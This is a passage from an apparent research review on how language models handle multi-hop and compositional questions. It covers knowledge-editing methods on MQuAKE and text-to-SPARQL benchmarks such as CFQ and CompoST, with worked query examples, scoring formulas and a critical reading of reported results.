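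Llama 3 8B judged such conflicts correctly 78.5% of the time, and a small model trained to detect contradictions did so 92.0% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of making no mistake over four sub-questions is 38% for Llama 3 8B and 72% for the small model. Guo and colleagues' method uses the small model as its checker, and also explores several sub-questions at each step and drops the least promising. Replacing the checker with Llama 3 8B lowered the method's accuracy on MQuAKE from 53.1% to 38.1%. MeLLo gained little from a stronger main model, scoring 43.2% with GPT-4o mini and 45.3% with GPT-4o.

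Long chains are especially hard for MeLLo. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran it with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and measured 80.9% at two hops, 40.3% at three and 9.3% at four. If each hop succeeded about 90% of the time, as the two-hop figure implies, four hops would succeed about 65% of the time, so compounding errors alone cannot explain the drop.

Some recent methods skip the loop and put the relevant edits in the prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that a model's old knowledge may then override an edit in the prompt. In their example, an edit states that NASA makes the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the maker has its headquarters. One of their earlier models takes NASA as the maker but answers "Houston" instead of Washington, D.C. This example does not fully support their claim, because the model used the edit correctly and recalled an unedited fact incorrectly.

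They also found that a model trained with rewards only for its final answers reached 94.7% accuracy on MQuAKE but split the question into the right number of steps only 19.0% of the time. They call this a collapse, although the figure was 21.1% before this training. Rewarding the intermediate steps as well raised that figure to 94.9% and left final-answer accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.5%.

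## Turning compositional questions into SPARQL queries

MeLLo and similar methods work through a question one sub-question at a time. In another kind of test, the model turns the whole question into a single database query, and the database looks up the facts. The model has to work out which facts the question requires and how they connect, but it does not need to know the facts themselves, such as who was whose father.

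### How a query expresses a chain

SPARQL is the query language for databases made of triples, such as Wikidata and DBpedia, which holds facts extracted from Wikipedia. The core of a query is a list of triple patterns, which are triples with variables in some of the places. A variable begins with a question mark. With simplified names, the question about the 7th earl's paternal grandfather becomes:

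```
SELECT ?grandfather WHERE {
  Earl_7   father  ?father .
  ?father  father  ?grandfather .
}
```

The database looks for values that make every pattern match a stored triple. In the first pattern, `?father` can only be the 6th earl. The same variable is the subject of the second pattern, so `?grandfather` must be the 5th earl.

A variable shared by two patterns therefore stands for the bridge entity, and the model never has to name that entity. One variable can also stand for many entities. In *SQALER*, Atzeni, Bogojeska and Loukas (2021) write the question "Who starred in films directed by George Lucas?" as a logical formula with an unnamed film linking Lucas to the actors. In SPARQL, the film would be a variable that matches every film Lucas directed, and the database would return the casts of all of them.

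If a model uses a different variable in the second pattern, such as `?x father ?grandfather`, the query still runs, but it returns every father in the database. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) gives a harder example, a question about organisations that own stakes in unlisted companies based in their own country. The query must use one variable for the country of both the organisation and the company, and the company must be one in which that organisation owns a stake. A query that misses either link can still run without an error.

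### What a query shows, and how to score it

*MARS* (2026) defines the task as converting a question into a query, then running the query on the database to get the set of answers. The model can influence the answer only through the query. This is an advantage over a chain of thought, which may have no effect on the answer. The query also shows the structure of the whole question, so a researcher can see which hop is missing or wrongly attached. A correct query may still come from memory, because the model may have seen the benchmark's queries during training.

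To score a query, researchers usually run it, run the benchmark's reference query, and compare the two sets of results. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, give the formula:

F1 = 2 × |T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|)

F1 compares T, the set of results from the reference query, with G, the set from the model's query. Suppose the reference query returns four people and the model's query leaves out a condition, so it returns those four and four others. Its F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 8), or 0.67. A query with the wrong name for a relation often returns nothing and scores 0, even if its structure is correct. Macro F1 is the average F1 over all questions.

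*Assessing SPARQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models of the time had no trouble repairing syntax errors but often struggled to write a query with the right meaning.

### CFQ: familiar parts in new combinations

Researchers have used SPARQL to test systematicity, the ability to understand new combinations of parts that are already understood. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions). A program combined 443 rules to produce 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, each with a SPARQL query for Freebase, a database of triples.

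Keysers and colleagues call the basic parts atoms and their combinations compounds. If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", it has seen every atom in "Who produced Inception?" but not that compound. To measure how far the training data differ from the test data, they used this formula:

divergence = 1 − Σ*ₖ* *pₖ*^α × *qₖ*^(1−α)

Here *pₖ* is the share of the training data that item *k* makes up, and *qₖ* is its share of the test data. The result is 0 if the two sets have the same mix and 1 if they have nothing in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes a compound's exact share of the training data matter less than whether it occurs there at all. If one compound makes up half the training data and all the test data, the compound divergence is only 1 − 0.5^0.1, or about 0.07.

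They then divided the data so that the atoms had a divergence of at most 0.02 and the compounds about 0.7. They trained three networks from scratch, with placeholders such as "M0" in place of people's names and film titles. All three networks wrote more than 97% of the queries correctly with a random division of the data, but averaged 15% to 19% with the high-divergence division. The most common error was leaving out a clause. For example, the best network left out the clause for "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

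CFQ has several limitations. Freebase had shut down by the time the dataset came out, as *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (2021) points out, and researchers scored the text of the query instead of its results. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports that train-test splits with the same compound divergence differed in difficulty, so something besides new combinations affects the scores. The test queries were somewhat longer than the training queries, although Keysers and colleagues found that length explained much less of the variation in accuracy than compound divergence did.

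Pretrained language models do far better. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two of them on CFQ and SCAN. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. The figures are percentages of exactly correct outputs.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
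| CFQ, new combinations | 81.1 | 78.7 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69.0 | 78.1 |
| SCAN, longer sequences than in training | 11.9 | 18.4 |

The two SCAN rows suggest that these models combine familiar parts in new ways much more easily than they produce sequences longer than any in their training examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct complete outputs, raised the CFQ scores by two to three points and Llama's score on longer sequences to 23.4%, which is still low. Some of the improvement on CFQ since 2019 may come from contamination, because the dataset was public before these models were trained. More specialised methods come close to perfect scores on SCAN and CFQ, according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), but many need extra training data or an unusual architecture.

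### CompoST: known questions that contain a new one

Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) designed *CompoST* to test systematicity with queries that run on a real database. Following the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, they call an agent systematic if, whenever it understands some complex expressions, it also understands every other expression that the same parts and rules can produce. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should also understand "brown cat". Schmidt and colleagues count a language model as understanding a question if it can write a correct SPARQL query for it.

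Szabó also describes productivity, the ability to understand expressions one has never encountered. Schmidt and colleagues did not test it because nobody can reliably check what a model was trained on. Existing datasets of questions and queries did not suit their purpose because they seldom reuse the same parts in many combinations and do not record which questions contain which others.

One of their examples has three questions, shown here with shortened names:

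| Question | Triple patterns |
|---|---|
| Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama? | `Michelle_Obama spouse ?result` and `Malia_Obama parent ?result` |
| Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Robinson? | `Marian_Robinson child ?v1` and `?v1 spouse ?result` |
| Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Robinson and parent of Malia Obama? | `Marian_Robinson child ?v1` and `?v1 spouse ?result` and `Malia_Obama parent ?result` |

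All three questions draw on the same three facts: Marian Robinson's child is Michelle Obama, Michelle's spouse is Barack Obama, and Malia's parent is Barack Obama. The top question uses the facts about Michelle's spouse and Malia's parent, and the middle one uses the facts about Marian's child and Michelle's spouse. Together they contain everything in the bottom row, so a systematic model can write the bottom query by adding the pattern about Malia from the top row to the two patterns from the middle row. The variable `?v1` replaces Michelle Obama, whom the bottom question does not name.

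To produce such sets in bulk, Schmidt and colleagues searched a December 2022 copy of DBpedia for facts, or triples, arranged like a pitchfork, with several branches that meet at the answer. Each pattern had two or three branches (its breadth) and two or three triples along each branch (its depth), so the largest patterns had nine triples. A program used 1,070 hand-written dictionary entries covering 147 DBpedia properties to turn each pattern, and every connected part of it, into a question and a query. For variety, it reversed some triples and added descriptions such as "that is German".

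They made three datasets, each with 75 full patterns and 2,803 questions including the parts. The datasets differ in how much of a pattern a model may see in training:

| Dataset | Share of a pattern's edges allowed in a training question | Largest training question from a nine-edge pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 75% | 6 edges |
| Medium | up to 50% | 4 edges |
| Hard | up to 25%, but at least two edges | 2 edges |

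They sorted the remaining questions by size and used the smaller half for validation and the larger half for testing. The training questions contain every relation and every way of joining relations that the test requires.

Another version doesn't require the model to remember anything, because the prompt includes up to ten smaller questions with their queries, which together contain every part of the answer.

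### What the models scored

Schmidt and colleagues ran more than 400 experiments with five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o-mini. They tried several programs that search for the best prompt or choose the best examples for it, with and without a chain of thought. They also fine-tuned three models. The table gives the macro F1 of the best configuration on the test questions.

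| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| With solved examples | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All needed parts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| All needed parts in the prompt, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The paper reports the fine-tuned model's medium score as 0.26 in its abstract and results table but as 0.29 in its discussion of the results. The difference does not affect the trend.

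Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on its training questions, so it had learned the parts. On the hard dataset, it also did well on questions with three branches of one edge each, which are larger than any it had trained on. But its score fell to 0.01 on questions with three branches of three edges each.

F1 alone does not show whether a model that knows the parts can join them, so Schmidt and colleagues added a second score, the compositionality F1. It divides the questions as follows:

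- **True positive (TP):** the model answers the question correctly, and also every smaller question contained in it.
- **False positive (FP):** the model answers the question correctly but gets at least one of the smaller ones wrong.
- **False negative (FN):** the model gets the question wrong, although it answered smaller questions that together contain all its parts.

Other wrong answers do not count, because the model may not have known one of the parts. The score is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN). If a model gets the single facts and all three Obama questions right, the longest question is a true positive. If it gets only the longest one wrong, that question is a false negative. With 30 true positives, 10 false positives, 20 false negatives and 40 questions that do not count, the score is 60/90, or 0.67.

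The false negatives are the failures that the compositionality gap measures, extended from two-hop questions to larger ones. The false positives are correct answers without full support.

The fine-tuned model's compositionality F1 on the test questions was 0.31 for the easy dataset, 0.22 for the medium one and 0.10 for the hard one. When the prompt included all the parts, the best scores were 0.53, 0.57 and 0.43.

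This score is very strict for large questions. A pattern with three branches of three edges has about 70 smaller connected parts, and a mistake on any of them turns a correct answer into a false positive. If a model got each part right 98% of the time, independently, it would get all of them right for only about a quarter of such patterns. Plain F1 is therefore easier to interpret.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to interpret questions systematically. They add that success on CompoST would not prove that a model is systematic, but that failure under such controlled conditions strongly suggests that it is not. The inference from failure is sound only if nothing else in the test could cause the failures.

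### Could unfamiliar names explain the failures?

A DBpedia query must use DBpedia's own name for each relation, and these names are not always predictable. Smeros and colleagues examined 43 faulty results from their own system, which used language models from 2024 and 2025 to write DBpedia queries. In 20 of them, the query used a name from the wrong one of DBpedia's overlapping vocabularies, such as `dbp:origin` where the reference query had `dbo:origin`. In two more, it used a near-synonym, such as `deathPlace` instead of `placeOfDeath`. The system had evidently interpreted the question correctly in these 22 cases.

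Another 11 were errors in the reference queries. The reference query for the country with the highest population returned Mudikandam, an Indian village that the database lists as having 9.2 quintillion inhabitants, because it did not require the answer to be a country.

Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, measured the effect of names directly. They gave 11 open models questions about Wikidata, whose identifiers are numbers, in three ways. In the "supplied" condition, the prompt listed the identifiers needed for the correct query and their meanings. In the "masked" condition, it replaced them with made-up ones, so the models could not use remembered Wikidata queries. The figures are the shares of questions that the best model in each condition answered correctly.

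| Questions | No identifiers | Identifiers supplied | Identifiers masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9-plus, everyday questions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| MCWQ, questions derived from CFQ | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On everyday questions, names accounted for nearly all of the difference between failure and moderate success. The near-zero scores in the top row of the CompoST results, where models received only instructions and the question, are therefore no evidence about systematicity. The scores with solved examples are weak evidence, because the best model in that setting scored only 0.51 on the hard dataset's single-relation questions, which require no combining.

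Missing names cannot explain the other CompoST results. The fine-tuned model had learned the names well enough to score above 0.9 in training, and the prompts with all the needed parts also included the names. The MCWQ scores also show that supplying names is not enough for questions with many conditions. But some models in that study wrote few valid queries, so their low scores do not come only from a failure to combine the parts.

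### New combinations or larger ones?

CompoST's training set includes every part of a pattern up to the size limit, so each test question is larger than any training question from the same pattern. In the hard dataset, each test question is larger than any training question at all. A model could be good at combining familiar parts in new ways and still fail because the query is longer than any it was trained on. Fu and Liu's SCAN results show that the ability to recombine parts and the ability to handle greater length can differ widely.

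Szabó's definition includes larger expressions, so failing on them is strictly a failure of systematicity. By that standard, however, any system that makes occasional mistakes will fail on a long enough question. Compounding errors would cause some decline, but they don't explain the fine-tuned model's score of 0.01 on nine-edge questions. A model that gets two-edge questions right 95% of the time is about 97.5% reliable per edge, so it should get about 79% of nine-edge questions right. The fine-tuned model's training on short questions evidently did not carry over to long ones.

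Scores were much steadier when the parts were in the prompt. Llama 3.3 scored 0.57, 0.48 and 0.51 on the easy, medium and hard datasets, although the parts were much smaller in the hard one. The three datasets use different patterns, so the comparison is inexact, but Llama apparently built queries from two-edge parts about as well as from larger ones. The fine-tuned model's fall from 0.45 to 0.09 is therefore better evidence of the limits of fine-tuning on short examples than of a general inability to combine parts.

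### Could the wording mislead a careful reader?

Schmidt and colleagues kept the wording simple so that paraphrases would not affect the results, but simple wording can still be ambiguous. In the longest Obama question, "parent of Malia Obama" could describe the person to be found, as the reference query assumes, or Marian Robinson's child. Under the second reading, the last pattern uses `?v1` instead of `?result`. Both readings lead to Barack Obama here because he and Michelle are both Malia's parents.

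With most families of facts, the two readings would have different answers, and a model that answered the unintended one would usually score 0, even if it had combined every part correctly. A question with nine relations and several uses of "and" can have many readings. Schmidt and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 0.57 and a perfect score comes from ambiguity. Llama's prompt contained solved examples, which would have helped it learn the intended reading.

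### Would stronger models do better?

All five models in the CompoST experiments date from 2024, and the four open ones were compressed to about four bits per weight. None was a reasoning model. Gashkov and colleagues tested four reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family. The best of these scored 0.46 on everyday questions with identifiers supplied, while Mistral-Large, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.61. But the R1 models were also compressed, and one of them wrote only 10 valid queries for 155 MCWQ questions, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether reasoning helps.

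In more recent tests, stronger models did clearly better. Mohr and colleagues built a system that matches the phrases in a question to the database's names for them before a language model writes the query. The table gives the system's F1 score, in percent, with four language models.

| Model | QALD-10 (Wikidata) | QALD-9-Plus (DBpedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 59.8 |
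| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.9 | 74.1 |

The improved search for names contributed 5 to 10 points to each score, and the smallest model gained the most from it on both benchmarks. Having the system also check a draft query against the question and revise its instructions raised GPT-5.5's scores to 64.7 and 76.8.

Smeros and colleagues entered a system based on GPT-5.2 in a 2026 competition. It scored 0.72 on English questions about DBpedia and 0.78 on Spanish ones. On a private company's database, it scored 0.85 in English and 0.81 in German. The database was not public, so the model is unlikely to have learned its contents in training, although the system had the previous year's questions as examples.

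These scores are far above those on CompoST, but the questions are much shorter. Most queries in the previous year's competition had only one to three triple patterns. Smeros and colleagues also tested earlier versions of their system on biology databases, where some queries have ten times as many patterns. The F1 was 0.41 on one of these, the protein database UniProt. Length may not be the only cause of the lower score, because biology queries also need specialist vocabulary.

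Other evidence suggests that current models would do better on CompoST than those of 2024. In Liu, Fu and Wu's tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked the given steps of MuSiQue questions almost perfectly. Deciding where two patterns should share a variable takes a similar skill, though the MuSiQue chains are short.

CompoST's strongest evidence comes from two results. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini collapsed on large questions even though it demonstrably knew their parts. Scores also reached at most 0.57 when the parts were in the prompt, which neither missing names nor missing facts can explain. Both results apply only to the models tested, and neither shows whether the models struggled because the combinations were new or because they were larger.

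To separate them, one could train a model on some of the four-edge DBpedia questions and hold out others of the same size whose parts still appear in the training set. This would combine the main idea of CFQ with queries that a database can run. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another helpful control by supplying every entity and relation the query needs in the prompt, so the model only has to work out the structure.
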